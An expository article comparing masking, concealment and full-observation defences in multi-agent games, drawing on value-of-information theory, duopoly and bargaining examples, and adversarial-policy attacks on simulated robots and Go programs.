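# Hiding information versus keeping full observation as defences in multi-agent games

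## What each player sees, and three kinds of defence

In a multi-agent game, two or more decision-makers, called agents or players, act in a shared environment, and the result for each depends on what the others do. Researchers use such games to train software that has to cope with opponents, and to find out how that software fails. You Shall Not Pass is a small example. In this game, from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017), two simulated humanoid robots start face to face. The runner tries to reach a finish line on the far side, and the blocker tries to stop it.

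At every moment, the runner receives the position of the blocker's joints along with readings from its own body, which it can use to steer around a tackle. The blocker controls its own joints, so it also controls part of the input to the runner's control system. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained a blocker that exploits this. It lies on the ground in a contorted posture and never stands up. The runner, which competes well against upright opponents, falls over without the two touching.

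One way to protect the runner is to hide information. Another is to leave everything in view and make the runner harder to fool. The *defender* is the agent being protected, here the runner. Many papers call it the "victim". An *adversary* is an opponent trained or chosen to exploit one particular defender. A *normal opponent* plays the game well in general and was not built with this defender in mind.

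### The parts of a game

The state $s$ fully describes the situation at one moment. In You Shall Not Pass, it records where both bodies are and how they are moving. Each player picks an action, $a_d$ for the defender and $a_a$ for the adversary. The actions in this game are forces at the robots' joints. A transition function $T(s' \mid s, a_d, a_a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$, and each player has a reward function that scores what happens.

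Each player also has an observation function. $O_d(o \mid s)$ is the probability that the defender receives observation $o$ when the true state is $s$, and $O_a$ is the corresponding probability for the adversary. *Secure Control in Partially Observable Environments to Satisfy LTL Specifications* (2020) defines its game with these two functions. The model is usually called a partially observable stochastic game. If both functions return the true state, it becomes an ordinary stochastic game, or Markov game.

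Each robot in You Shall Not Pass observes only its own joint angles and velocities, the contact forces on its body, and the other robot's relative position and joint angles. Bansal and colleagues withheld the rest of the state to stay closer to real-world conditions.

An adversary in this model, such as the blocker that lies down in front of the defender, can change what the defender observes only by acting in the world. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian, who can walk into the view of a self-driving car's camera but cannot make a building disappear from the image. Another line of research studies a stronger attacker that tampers with the sensor itself. In the state-adversarial model that *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) analyses, the adversary chooses the defender's observation directly from a permitted set for each state.

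### Policies, best responses and exploitability

A *policy* is a rule that turns what an agent has observed into probabilities over its actions. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses the general form, in which the rule depends on the agent's whole history of observations and actions. Bansal and colleagues gave the runner a narrower policy, a neural network without memory that reacts only to the present observation. A policy simple enough to calculate with is that of a rock-paper-scissors player who picks rock half the time, paper a quarter of the time and scissors a quarter of the time.

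A game is *zero-sum* if one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum when a win counts +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. You Shall Not Pass was not quite zero-sum as Bansal and colleagues first scored it. The runner lost 1000 whenever the blocker stopped it, but the blocker got +1000 only if it was still standing at the end, and 0 if it had fallen. Gleave and colleagues counted only whether the runner got through. This change matters for their attack because the prone blocker would have scored 0 for its wins under the original scoring.

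A *best response* to a policy is a policy that scores highest against it on average. The best response to the rock-heavy player is to play paper every time, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of +1/4 a round. An *equilibrium* is a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with equal probability. Every equilibrium of a finite two-player zero-sum game gives the same average result, called the *value* of the game, which is 0 for rock-paper-scissors.

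*Exploitability* is how much a best-responding opponent gains against a fixed policy, beyond the value of the game. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, build their measure from this gap, which for a defender's policy $\pi_d$ is

$$e(\pi_d) = v^* - \min_{\pi_a} v(\pi_d, \pi_a),$$

where $v(\pi_d, \pi_a)$ is the defender's average result against the adversary's policy $\pi_a$ and $v^*$ is the value of the game to the defender. The rock-heavy player has an exploitability of $0 - (-1/4) = 1/4$. The player who mixes evenly has an exploitability of 0. Outside zero-sum games the measure is harder to interpret: Gleave and colleagues point out that in collaborative settings such as driving, even an optimal policy may be exploitable.

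The even mixer is safe, but on average it wins nothing from the rock-heavy player, who could be exploited. A more attentive player might choose whatever beats the opponent's previous move. Against someone who always plays rock, this player wins every round after the first. Against an adversary who knows the rule, it loses every round after the first. Having just played rock, the adversary expects paper and plays scissors, then expects rock and plays paper, and so on. *Responsiveness* is how far an agent's actions change usefully with what its opponent does, and this player's rule makes it both responsive and exploitable.

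In large games nobody can compute exploitability exactly, because the calculation must cover the entire tree of possible play. Timbers and colleagues call the calculation barely feasible for a two-player form of limit poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points, and Go has about $10^{170}$. The practical substitute is to train an adversary and measure how much it wins. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that this gives only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better adversary might exist.

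The bound can be tight or rather loose. Timbers and colleagues checked theirs on games where the true value is known. Against a learned agent, their trained opponents recovered 93% of that value in Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker, and 97% in Liar's Dice. In a much larger poker game, against a player who always calls, they recovered 69%. An adversary's failure to win much is therefore weak evidence that the defender is safe.

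Even the exact exploitability figure doesn't measure how hard a player's weakness is to find. A chess player who resigns on move one and a master who loses only to one line of play are equally exploitable by this measure, because a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest also recording how much training the adversary needed, which would distinguish the two players.

### Perfect and imperfect information

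In a game of perfect information, such as Go, the standard example, players move one at a time, and each knows the whole state and every earlier move. In a game of imperfect information, something is hidden from at least one player, such as the opponent's cards in poker. Timbers and colleagues describe the difference using *information states*, the sets of histories that a player cannot tell apart. Each set holds a single history in Go, but in poker it holds one for every hand the opponent might have.

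Rock-paper-scissors is also a game of imperfect information, because each player chooses without knowing the other's current choice. So is You Shall Not Pass, where both robots move at once and neither sees the full state.

Even in a game of perfect information such as Go, a player can hide its policy. The opponent sees every stone on the board but not the reasoning, or the neural network, that will choose the next move. How much an attacker knows about that network is a separate assumption. Wang and colleagues gave their attacker what they call gray-box access, which let it run the defender's network on any position but not read its weights. Gleave and colleagues assumed less access and let the adversary see only the defender's actions.

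### The adversary's problem against a frozen defender

Developers commonly train a policy, test it and then deploy it without further learning. Gleave and colleagues note that this is standard practice in safety-critical systems, because retraining after the tests could introduce new faults. Freezing the policy also makes the attacker's work much simpler, because the attacker can treat the defender as a fixed part of the environment rather than an opponent that keeps changing, as it would if both were learning.

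For a defender without memory, with its observation function written out, the reduction looks like this:

$$T_a(s' \mid s, a_a) = \sum_{o,\,a_d} O_d(o \mid s)\; \pi_d(a_d \mid o)\; T(s' \mid s, a_d, a_a).$$

From left to right, the terms on the right-hand side give the probability of the defender's observation given the state, of the defender's action given that observation, and of the next state given the current state and both players' actions. These probabilities stay the same from one game to the next, so the sum is a fixed transition function that depends only on the state and the adversary's action. The rewards reduce to a function of the same two things. The adversary therefore faces a Markov decision process, a problem with one decision-maker. This is the standard problem of reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error.

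The adversary does not need to know $T_a$, because it can play repeatedly against the defender and learn from the results. Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries this way using Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used general-purpose learning algorithm, for less than 3% of the timesteps used to train the defenders. An *adversarial policy* is a way of acting, learned against a fixed defender, that beats that defender by provoking its mistakes. It need not play well against other opponents. Wang and colleagues trained adversaries that beat a superhuman Go program but lose to amateurs.

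In *SUB-PLAY*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) prove that the same reduction holds for teams of agents when the attacking team observes only part of the state. Incomplete knowledge makes the attackers' task harder, but the defending team is still a fixed part of their environment.

The reduction depends on the defender's policy staying fixed. *Anticipating Oblivious Opponents in Stochastic Games* (2024) considers an opponent that switches among several fixed policies at random, regardless of what the other player does. The other player's problem is still one-sided, but it is harder because the player has to infer which policy is active. If the defender keeps learning from the adversary's play, the problem becomes a two-sided game again. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) gives the objectives for both attacks and adversarial training. In an attack,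 the adversary minimises the score of a fixed defender, whereas in adversarial training the adversary minimises that score while the defender maximises it.

### Two meanings of "reducing visible information"

A proposal to protect an agent by reducing visible information can mean either of two things, and they change different parts of the game.

*Masking* changes $O_d$ by removing or overwriting part of what the defender observes, usually the part that the adversary can influence. Gleave and colleagues used it as a test, replacing the blocker's position in the runner's input with a constant. In the equation above, the defender's action then no longer depends on the masked quantity, so the adversary cannot steer the defender by varying it. Masking does not change the physics in $T$, so a blocker that the runner cannot see can still trip the runner.

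*Concealment* limits what the adversary can observe of the defender's state, choices or policy, either by changing $O_a$ or by restricting the adversary's access to $\pi_d$. The defender's own view and behaviour do not change. The defender's weakness therefore remains, and an adversary that finds it can still exploit it, but the adversary has less information to help find it.

The term "partial observability" is confusing here because it covers both concealment and masking. In Ma and colleagues' formal model in *SUB-PLAY*, the defenders receive the complete state and the attackers have the restricted view, although the paper's full title, which refers to attacks on "partially observed" systems, could suggest that the defenders' view is restricted. Results about such a game bear on concealment but provide little evidence about masking. The one-sided game in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent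 SA-MDPs*, where one player learns the state at each stage and the other does not, could represent either, depending on which player is the defender.

A *full-observation defence* leaves the defender's view intact and changes $\pi_d$ itself, through more training, search during play, or a different choice of policy. Its typical weakness is a *fresh adversary*, one newly trained against the defended agent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that none of their defences withstood one. Some full-observation defences also assume a lot about the attacker. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that PATROL, a game-theoretic defence, works with one defender and one adversary in a zero-sum game and assumes the defender already knows the attacker's agent.

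| Defence | Who loses information | What the defender gains | What the defender risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | The defender, about the adversary | The adversary cannot steer it through the masked signals | Worse play against normal opponents, whose moves it also misses |
| Concealment | The adversary, about the defender | An attack is harder to find or to aim, and the defender plays as before | The adversary infers the hidden facts from play, or obtains them elsewhere, and the weakness is still there |
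| Full observation | Nobody | Known attacks lose force, and the defender can still respond to its opponent | A fresh adversary finds another weakness, after a costly round of training |

Randomisation can fall in either of the last two rows, depending on whether it relies on secrecy. A rock-paper-scissors player who mixes evenly has a full-observation defence, because no response to the policy gains anything even if the player publishes it. Another player might secretly choose one of three lopsided policies at the start of a match and keep to it. This is concealment, because it depends on the adversary not knowing which policy was chosen, and the protection wears off as the adversary observes more moves.

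## When seeing less can help a player

Before deciding whether to hide information from a defender, a designer should first ask whether a defender who reasons perfectly could gain from seeing less. If so, hiding information might be right however well the defender reasons. If not, any benefit from hiding it comes from a flaw in the defender, and the designer can consider fixing that flaw instead. Whether a perfect reasoner could gain depends mainly on whether the game is zero-sum.

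### One decision-maker and no opponent

Free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that acts alone, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then picks the action with the highest expected utility. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967). Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage had reached related results before him, as Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

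The proof is short. The agent chooses an action $a$, and its payoff $u(a,h)$ depends on an unknown fact $h$. Before choosing, it can observe a signal $e$. Looking first is worth the left-hand side below, and acting without looking is worth the right-hand side:

$$\sum_e \max_a \sum_h P(h,e)\,u(a,h) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_e \sum_h P(h,e)\,u(a,h).$$

On the left, the agent picks the best action for each signal, while on the right it has to use one action for all of them. That one action is still available after every signal, so the left-hand side cannot be smaller.

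Ahmed and Salow illustrate the theorem in *Don't Look Now* with a bet on a racehorse that wins or loses a dollar. If the bettor gives the horse an even chance, the bet is worth nothing on average. A tipster predicts a win half the time, and the horse wins 80% of the races after that prediction and 20% otherwise. A bettor who bets only when the tipster predicts a win makes 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = $0.30 on average. If the tipster knows nothing, listening is worth zero, the same as betting without a tip. The theorem concerns averages as the bettor judges them beforehand, so an individual tip can still mislead.

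David Blackwell had compared signals more generally in 1953. One signal is a *garbling* of another if it can be produced from the other by adding noise, without consulting the true state. Replacing the blocker's position with a constant is an extreme garbling of what the runner sees. By Blackwell's theorem, one signal is at least as useful as another in every single-agent problem with finitely many states and signals if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020) review the theorem in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*.

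Good's theorem applies only when getting the information takes no money or time and gives up no other opportunity, and when the agent knows exactly what it has observed. Ahmed and Salow describe a case where the second condition fails. An unmarked clock has a single hand with 60 possible positions, and an observer can read it only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the observer can narrow it down to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so a bet on "even" that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar looks attractive, but it loses. At every position, the reading makes the wrong answer to "odd or even" look more likely, so this observer would do better not to look. The example is contested because some philosophers deny that an observer could fail to know what its own evidence is.

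A more important condition here is that looking must not change the events on which the agent's success depends. An opponent who knows that the agent will look may act differently as a result. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) identifies games as a setting where the guarantee fails for this reason.

### Two ideal players in a zero-sum game

Good's result extends to zero-sum games, where extra information cannot hurt a player. However, *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) warns that it is not enough to argue that the player can always ignore the information, because the opponent may change its play on learning that the player can see more. Comparing what the player can *guarantee* with and without the information avoids this problem.

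Let $\Pi_M$ be the set of policies open to a masked defender and $\Pi_F$ the set open to the same defender with a full view. Every policy in $\Pi_M$ is also in $\Pi_F$, because a defender with a full view can disregard whatever the mask would have hidden. The adversary's set $\Pi_a$ is the same in both cases. Therefore

$$\max_{\pi_d \in \Pi_F}\; \min_{\pi_a \in \Pi_a} v(\pi_d,\pi_a) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi_d \in \Pi_M}\; \min_{\pi_a \in \Pi_a} v(\pi_d,\pi_a).$$

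The minimum covers every adversary, including one that behaves oddly because it knows the defender is watching. In a finite two-player zero-sum game where the players may randomise and remember what they have seen, the best guarantee equals the value of the game, so masking never helps an ideal defender. Similarly, concealment never hurts an ideal defender, because hiding something from the adversary removes policies from $\Pi_a$, and the minimum over a smaller set cannot be lower.

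Seeing more does not hurt an ideal player, even if the adversary controls what the player sees. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the opponent first shows a card naming a move, and may lie. A player who always plays the move that beats the card will lose every round to an opponent who shows rock and plays scissors. An ideal player ignores the card and chooses each move with equal probability, for an average score of 0, the same as if blindfolded. If an honest but unreliable machine draws the card instead, naming the opponent's real move half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, playing to beat the card wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. The average score is then +1/4, an advantage the player would lose if blindfolded.

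A theorem by Marcin Pęski, which Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel state and extend, makes this result exact for games in which each player receives one signal and acts once. When the players' signals have independent noise, one arrangement of information is at least as good for a player as another in every such zero-sum game if and only if it informs that player at least as well and the opponent no better. A change that makes both players strictly less informed, as fog over the whole playing field might, therefore helps the defender in some games and hurts it in others, and there is no general rule for predicting which.

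Hiding a poker hand is valuable because the opponent's best reply depends on the cards, but an ideal player gains nothing by hiding an equilibrium policy, such as choosing each move with equal probability in rock-paper-scissors. In a repeated game, acting on a secret can reveal it, which reduces its value but never leaves the player worse off for knowing it, because the player could have ignored it.

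The proof depends on three assumptions.

- **Free information.** If a sensor adds weight to a robot or reading it takes time, a defender may do better without it.
- **Unlimited reasoning.** The defender must be able to find and carry out the best policy in the larger set $\Pi_F$. A neural network that receives more inputs has to learn which of them to disregard, and training may not get it there.
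- **One decision-maker per side.** *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* relaxes this for teams with a common goal, proving under suitable conditions that more information cannot hurt the team. Players with partly different goals are in a game with each other as well, and that game is not zero-sum.

### A follower who sees too much

Zero-sum scoring suits chess and poker, but *Learning the Value of Value Learning* describes markets and diplomacy as not typically having rigid zero-sum structures. When both players can gain or lose together, even an ideal player may be better off seeing less.

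The standard example is a duopoly, a market with two firms selling the same product. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) use it in *Value of information in noncooperative games* to show information having a negative value. Here is a version with numbers. The firms produce amounts $q_1$ and $q_2$ at no cost, and the price is $12 - q_1 - q_2$. Firm 2's profit is $q_2(12 - q_1 - q_2)$, which is highest when

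$$q_2 = \frac{12 - q_1}{2}.$$

If the firms choose at the same time, firm 1 follows the same rule with the subscripts exchanged. Both rules are satisfied only when each firm produces 4. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

Suppose instead that firm 2 sees firm 1's output before choosing its own. Firm 1, the leader, knows that firm 2, the follower, will apply the formula above. Substituting that formula into the leader's profit gives $q_1(12 - q_1)/2$, which is highest at $q_1 = 6$. The follower then produces 3 and the price falls to 3. The leader earns 18 and the follower 9.

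| | Leader's output | Follower's output | Price | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower cannot see | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Follower can see | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |

Seeing the leader's output lowers the follower's payoff by 7. She could announce that she will ignore what she sees and produce 4 regardless, but the leader has no reason to believe her, because once the leader has produced 6, producing 4 would earn her only 8. As Bertschinger and colleagues put it, the follower cannot credibly ignore the information.

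The zero-sum proof fails here because the leader is not trying to minimise the follower's profit. The leader could hurt the follower most by flooding the market and driving the price to zero, so the follower's guaranteed profit is 0 whether or not it sees the leader's output. But outside zero-sum games this guarantee no longer determines what happens between ideal players, and the leader can earn more by not flooding the market. Hiding its output also lowers the leader's own profit from 18 to 16.

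More information can leave every player worse off. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel repeat an example by Bassan and colleagues in which two players guess the colour of a card in turn, with the second hearing the first's guess. Each gets $2 if their guesses match; otherwise, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, the second player guesses differently from the first, and they average $3 each. When both have seen the card, both name the true colour and get $2 each.

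Bertschinger and colleagues go further and prove that, except in special cases, every game can have a negative marginal value of information unless one restricts how the game may change. Their result concerns very small changes in a player's information. It also requires choosing which equilibrium to follow, because a game with several equilibria has no unique "before" and "after" to compare.

### Commitments and the uses of not looking

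The leader gains in the duopoly by making a *commitment*, a choice that it cannot take back and that the other player knows about. The game of Chicken shows the same thing. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, she gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both swerve they get 0, and if neither does they crash and get −10 each. When neither can see what the other will do, one equilibrium has each driver going straight with probability 1/10, for an average of −0.1. If one driver throws her steering wheel out of the window and the other sees it, the other should swerve and get −1. But Chicken without sight also has two equilibria in which one particular driver always swerves. A driver who expected to be the one swerving already expected −1, so she loses nothing by looking. Bertschinger and colleagues describe this difficulty.

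In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat or commitment has to reach the other party to work, so a person can escape it by visibly cutting off communication beforehand. The other party has to know about the cut, because a blindfold does not protect a driver whose opponent throws away her steering wheel thinking he can see her.

Bagwell (1995) argued in *Commitment and observability in games* that the leader's move need not be hidden completely, because even slight noise in the follower's observation eliminates the leader's advantage. In the duopoly, suppose the follower is certain that the leader will produce 6. If her noisy signal reads 4, she assumes the signal is wrong and produces 3 anyway. But if she produces 3 whatever the signal, the leader can raise its profit from 18 to 20.25 by producing 4.5 instead of 6, so the expectation of 6 cannot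 hold. The same reasoning rules out every prediction except 4 and 4, the result when both firms choose simultaneously.

The argument assumes that both firms use pure strategies, meaning they do not randomise. A direct reply, *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, shows that when the noise is small, Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation. Turocy (2016) points out in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* that Bagwell had noticed such an equilibrium himself.

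A reduced duopoly illustrates the disagreement. The leader can produce only 4 or 6, the follower can produce only 3 or 4, and the follower's signal of the leader's output is wrong 1% of the time. In one equilibrium, the leader produces 6 with probability 0.99. The follower produces 3 whenever she sees 6, and about half the time when she sees 4. Because the leader sometimes produces 4, a signal of 4 may be correct, so she has reason to respond to it. The leader earns about 17.97 and the follower about 9.06, almost what they would earn if she saw the leader's output perfectly. The pure equilibrium, in which each firm earns 16, also exists. Adding noise to the follower's signal may therefore protect her completely or hardly at all, depending on which equilibrium the firms reach.

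Later work is similarly divided. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) proved that, except in games with special payoffs, at least one outcome of the noiseless game is approximately preserved when the noise is small. In *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, Bhaskar (2009) found an exception in which the leader must first buy an input from a supplier who sets the price.

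Making observation costly can also weaken a commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the leader's action gives the same equilibrium payoffs as if the action were unobservable, because a follower who is sure what she would see has no reason to pay to see it. *The value of commitment in contests and tournaments when observation is costly* (Morgan and Vardy, 2007) shows that commitment loses all its value when the follower can pay to observe the leader's effort, but keeps it when she can pay to observe how effective the effort was. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) shows that if she can choose how precise a signal to buy, there is a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

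Theory leaves the matter open, but there is some evidence from human players. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment on four versions of a game like Bagwell's, with signals of different quality. Among experienced players, the results did not support Bagwell's prediction, so a designer should not count on a small amount of noise to defeat a commitment.

### A bargaining experiment on looking away

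Choosing not to look is odd, and people might not think of it. *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) tested this with 254 participants at the University of Copenhagen. Two players, A and B, divided 100 points by each demanding a number of points. If the demands added up to 100 or less, both players got what they demanded. Otherwise, both got nothing.

A always demanded first. If B sees A's demand, theory predicts that A will ask for 99 or 100 and B will settle for whatever is left. If A knows that B cannot see it, many divisions are possible in equilibrium, and Poulsen and Roos assumed that the players would choose the obvious one, 50 each. They ran four versions of the game:

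- B decided beforehand whether to see A's demand, and A learned of the decision.
- B decided beforehand, but A did not learn of the decision.
- B decided only after A had made the demand.
- B always saw A's demand.

Participants kept one role for 15 rounds and met a randomly chosen partner in each. When A knew whether B would look, fewer than 40% of B players looked away at first, but more than 85% did towards the end, and the average over all rounds was 70.7%. When A did not know, looking away could not influence A's demand, and only 18.2% of B players did it. When B decided after A's demand, 11.2% did. Participants took several rounds to learn to avoid harmful information, but they saw the value of useful information from the start.

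| Version of the game | B's choice | A's average earnings | B's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knows B's choice | Does not look | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| A knows B's choice | Looks | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| A does not know B's choice | Does not look | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| A does not know B's choice | Looks | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| B always sees the demand | None | 48.9 | 34.6 |

B gained from not seeing A's demand if A knew that B had not looked, but lost out otherwise. When A knew, A demanded exactly 50 in 89.8% of cases. When A did not know, A still demanded about 60 on average, B asked for about 49 without seeing A's demand, and they often ended up with nothing.

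Comparing B players who looked with those who did not is imperfect, because they chose for themselves and looked more often in the early rounds. A better baseline is the version in which B always saw the demand, where B averaged 34.6 points. When B was visibly blind to the demand, B averaged 11.7 points more than in that version and A averaged only 2.8 less. Most of B's gain came from fewer failed bargains. B players who could see a greedy demand often punished it by asking for too much themselves, and 70% did so when A demanded 80. A zero-sum game offers no such gain, because it has no shared loss to avoid.

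People may not learn as easily in other games that waiting to see the other player's move can hurt them. Poulsen and Roos contrast their result with a duopoly experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann, in which many participants waited to see the other firm's output even though moving early was always better for them. Poulsen and Roos suggest that the danger of waiting was easier to grasp in their bargaining game because it was simpler.

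### Three reasons an opponent can exploit sight

**The defender errs.** It has a better policy available but has not found it. Ahmed and Salow cite the economist John Geanakoplos, whose list of such errors includes taking a signal at face value, forgetfulness and wishful thinking. The rock-paper-scissors player who believes the card is taking a signal at face value. Robots that do better blind against an adversary are examples either of this case or of the restricted rules described below. Against a fixed adversary, the defender is the only decision-maker, so Good's result applies and the best sighted reply is at least as good as the best blind one. If a mask improves the robot's results, that is therefore evidence that its sighted policy was not the best available to an ideal player. More training might remove the error and keep the benefits of sight.

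**The defender is rational but faces a commitment.** The duopoly follower's best response to the leader's output of 6 is to produce 3, so better training would not help her. She is worse off because the leader chose 6 knowing that she would respond. Hiding the leader's output from her can help, but only if the leader knows before choosing that it will be hidden. If the leader will produce 6 anyway, hiding it cannot improve her choice and may worsen it. In a two-player zero-sum game, a commitment cannot push an ideal defender below the value of the game, so this reason for masking does not apply.

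**The defender is restricted to a poor fixed rule.** The defender cannot switch to a better policy, perhaps because the designer can change the agent's inputs but cannot retrain it. The proof that masking never helps assumed that a defender with full sight could ignore what it saw, and a fixed rule may not allow this. The rock-paper-scissors player from earlier always plays whatever beats the opponent's previous move. If the designer masks that move by replacing it with the constant "rock", the player always plays paper, and a fresh adversary beats it every time with scissors. If the designer instead feeds the rule a uniformly random move each round, the player chooses each move with equal probability, and no adversary can beat it on average. Whether masking protects a player with a fixed rule therefore depends on how the rule responds to the replacement input.

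## Testing whether an attack works through what the defender sees

A mask cannot stop an adversary from physically getting in the way, so a designer considering one needs to know whether the attack works physically or through what the defender sees. Watching the game may not show which, because a runner that falls near a blocker may have tripped or reacted badly to what it saw.

Gleave and colleagues introduced a test that separates the two routes:

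1. Freeze the defender's policy, and record how often it wins against the adversary and against normal opponents.
2. Overwrite the part of the defender's input that describes the adversary with a constant. Leave the policy and the rest of the input alone.
3. Play the same adversary against this masked defender, with no further training on either side.
4. Play the normal opponents against the masked defender to measure what the mask costs.

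The constant should be a value the defender often saw in training. Gleave and colleagues used the opponent's position at a typical start of a game, so the masked runner always sees a blocker standing where blockers usually begin. Setting the inputs to zero would be simpler, but zeros might describe a posture that no opponent takes, so the mask itself could confuse the defender.

### The runner that does better blind

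Gleave and colleagues ran the test on You Shall Not Pass and three more of Bansal and colleagues' games. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout between two humanoids. In Sumo Humans, a wrestler wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen. Sumo Ants has the same rules but uses four-legged robots. The defenders had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion timesteps by self-play, which here meant practising against earlier versions of their opponents.

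Each adversary trained for 20 million timesteps, about eight hours on four processor cores, and received a reward only at the end of each game. Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries from different random starting points against each defender, kept the best, and then played 1,000 games for every pairing. In You Shall Not Pass, the blockers won as follows:

| Runner | Games won by the adversary | Games won by the normal blocker |
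|---|---|---|
| Full view | 86% | 47% |
| Masked | 1% | 78% |

Over 1,000 games, chance moves these percentages by about three points either way, so the changes are far too large to be noise. The masked runner does badly against the normal blocker because it cannot see a tackle coming, but it gets past the adversary easily because nothing blocks its path.

A masked runner moves differently, so it might recover simply because a physical attack timed to the seeing runner's stride misses it. Gleave and colleagues can rule this out in You Shall Not Pass because the adversary made the seeing runner fall without touching it.

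They report a similar but less clear pattern in the other games. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Gleave explained that a blindfolded kicker might still score by kicking in any direction, because the adversarial goalie is not trying to block the ball.

The four results form a cycle. The adversary beats the seeing runner, which narrowly beats the normal blocker, which beats the masked runner, which beats the adversary. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, compares this to rock-paper-scissors. This is called *non-transitivity*, which means the policies can't be ranked so that the higher-ranked one always wins. Real football and sumo are roughly transitive, since professionals reliably beat amateurs. Gleave suggests that the cycle may help explain why self-play left the runner vulnerable, because self-play relies on the assumption that learning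 to beat the current opponent also improves play against others.

A cycle can come from a narrow fault in one policy without reflecting anything deep about the game. In the interview with Filan, Gleave described modifying an optimal policy so that it resigns when it recognises one particular opponent. That opponent can then beat a nearly perfect player despite being very weak. The cycle in You Shall Not Pass might likewise come from a fault in how the runner plays in a small set of situations.

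### Is the adversary merely strange?

A blocker writhing on the ground is unlike anything the runner met in training, so Gleave and colleagues tested whether any sufficiently odd opponent would make the runner fall, or whether the adversary had learned something specific about this defender. They tried two simple opponents, one that takes random actions and one that applies no force at its joints. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the two Sumo games, so strangeness alone does not explain the attack in those games.

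The control is less conclusive in Kick and Defend, where the random and motionless goalies won between 30% and 50% of games. Against the median kicker, the adversary won 93% and the normal goalie 80%, according to slides by Gleave and colleagues. The adversary does much better than a random goalie, but a good part of its success could come from kickers that sometimes fail even against a random or motionless one.

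The random control matters even more in cooperative games. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* criticises earlier work in which the attacker takes over one member of a team. The team may fail because the attacker misleads the other members, or just because the team has lost a useful member. In the paper's experiments, making one member act at random greatly raised the failure rate.

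Gleave and colleagues also looked inside the defenders. They recorded the *activations*, the outputs of the network's internal units, and joined them into a list $x$ of 128 numbers at each timestep. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes how likely each list is as a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions:

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k).$$

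They fitted the weights $w_k$, centres $\mu_k$ and spreads $\Sigma_k$ to 20,000 timesteps of play against one normal opponent. A low $p(x)$ in another game means the network is in a state it rarely enters in normal play.

The adversary produced the least likely activations in the defender of any opponent. Other normal opponents produced activations almost as likely as fresh data from the first normal opponent, except in Sumo Humans, where they looked as unusual as the random opponent. But the random opponent's activations were only slightly more likely than the adversary's, and the random opponent almost never won in You Shall Not Pass. Unusual activations therefore accompany the attack but are not enough to cause a defeat. They might be useful as a warning sign, but the mask gives better evidence about cause because it changes only the input.

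Neither method explains why a particular posture makes the runner fall. Gleave told Filan his best guess, which is that the defender learned a reaction that is useful in normal play. For example, if the way a goalie faces predicts which way it will dive, the kicker might learn to step the other way. A goalie that twists its limbs into an extreme position could then trigger such a large correction that the kicker loses its balance.

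### Does it matter how much the adversary controls?

Image classifiers tend to be easier to fool when their inputs have more dimensions, meaning more numbers an attacker can vary. Gleave and colleagues expected the same of their robots. The adversary's body accounts for 24 numbers in the defender's input in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants. As predicted, the adversary did much worse in Sumo Ants.

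This comparison changes both how stable the defender is and how many numbers it sees. An ant has four legs and a low centre of mass, and Gleave told Filan that it stays up even if its joints push with constant force, whereas a humanoid is always balancing. The ants may have resisted the attack because they are hard to knock over rather than because they see fewer numbers. Filan proposed a better control, in which an ant adversary wrestles a humanoid defender. The defender would be as unsteady as in the humanoid matches but would see an opponent with a simpler body. Gleave liked the idea but had not tried it, because his team was attacking robots that OpenAI had already trained, and OpenAI had not trained any for that match.

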